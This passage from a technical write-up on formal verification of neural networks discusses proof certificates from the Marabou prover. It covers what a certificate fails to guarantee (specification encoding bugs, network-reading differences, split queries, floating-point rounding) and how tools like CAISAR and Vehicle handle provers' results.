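Marabou can produce proofs for several piecewise-linear functions, such as ReLU, but it also accepts other non-linear functions, so it can return a Valid verdict for which it cannot produce a certificate. Marabou took part in VNN-COMP 2024 but is not among the 13 tools in the 2026 competition, and none of the 2026 teams mentions certificates in its tool description. For now, an applicant may have to choose between the strongest provers and one whose proofs an assessor can check.

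Provers with probabilistic guarantees have no established form of certificate either. *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* expects them to run into the same problem.

### From a certificate back to the specification

A certificate proves a statement about a set of equations, but not that those equations encode the user's property. Suppose a user asks for robustness of the tiny network at (0.6, 0.4) with ε = 0.2, and a bug makes the platform write the bounds for 0.15. The certificate above is then correct, and every checker should accept it, but the user's property is false because B wins at (0.6, 0.2).

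The proof also doesn't cover how the prover reads the network, unless the checker reads the ONNX file independently. *PICID* checks proofs against an SMT-LIB description of the network, so somebody still has to show that this description matches the file. Differences in how Marabou's two interfaces read a network are one possible explanation for the conflict on property 10. If a misreading of this kind led to a wrong Valid, the certificate would not reveal it.

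For an edited network, the certificate applies to the new file rather than to the deployed ones. An additional program could compare the graphs to check that the new one contains exact copies of the original networks, joined by the arithmetic in the specification. CAISAR's translation rules are simple enough to make this feasible, and the program would be much smaller than a prover.

When CAISAR splits a goal, the assessor needs a certificate for each query and a reason to believe that the queries together cover the goal. Property 6 needs eight certificates from Marabou. Robustness of 100 handwritten digits could need 900. If one certificate were missing, part of the goal would be unproved even if all the others passed.

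Rounding errors also remain in the product, which calculates in floating point. Exact arithmetic in the checker removes them only from the proof.

No platform in this field appears to pass on provers' certificates. *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* notes that Vehicle and CAISAR depend on provers being correct, and lists integrating certified checkers into languages such as Vehicle as future work. CAISAR's release notes up to version 5.0 mention no support for certificates or certified checkers, and its older result type has no field for a proof. Vehicle's cache stores only the prover's answer.

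The formal semantics of VNN-LIB 2.0 removes one obstacle. Until a platform adds support, an applicant can export CAISAR's query and any edited network, run the proof-producing version of Marabou on them separately, and give the assessor the certificate and the hashes of both files.
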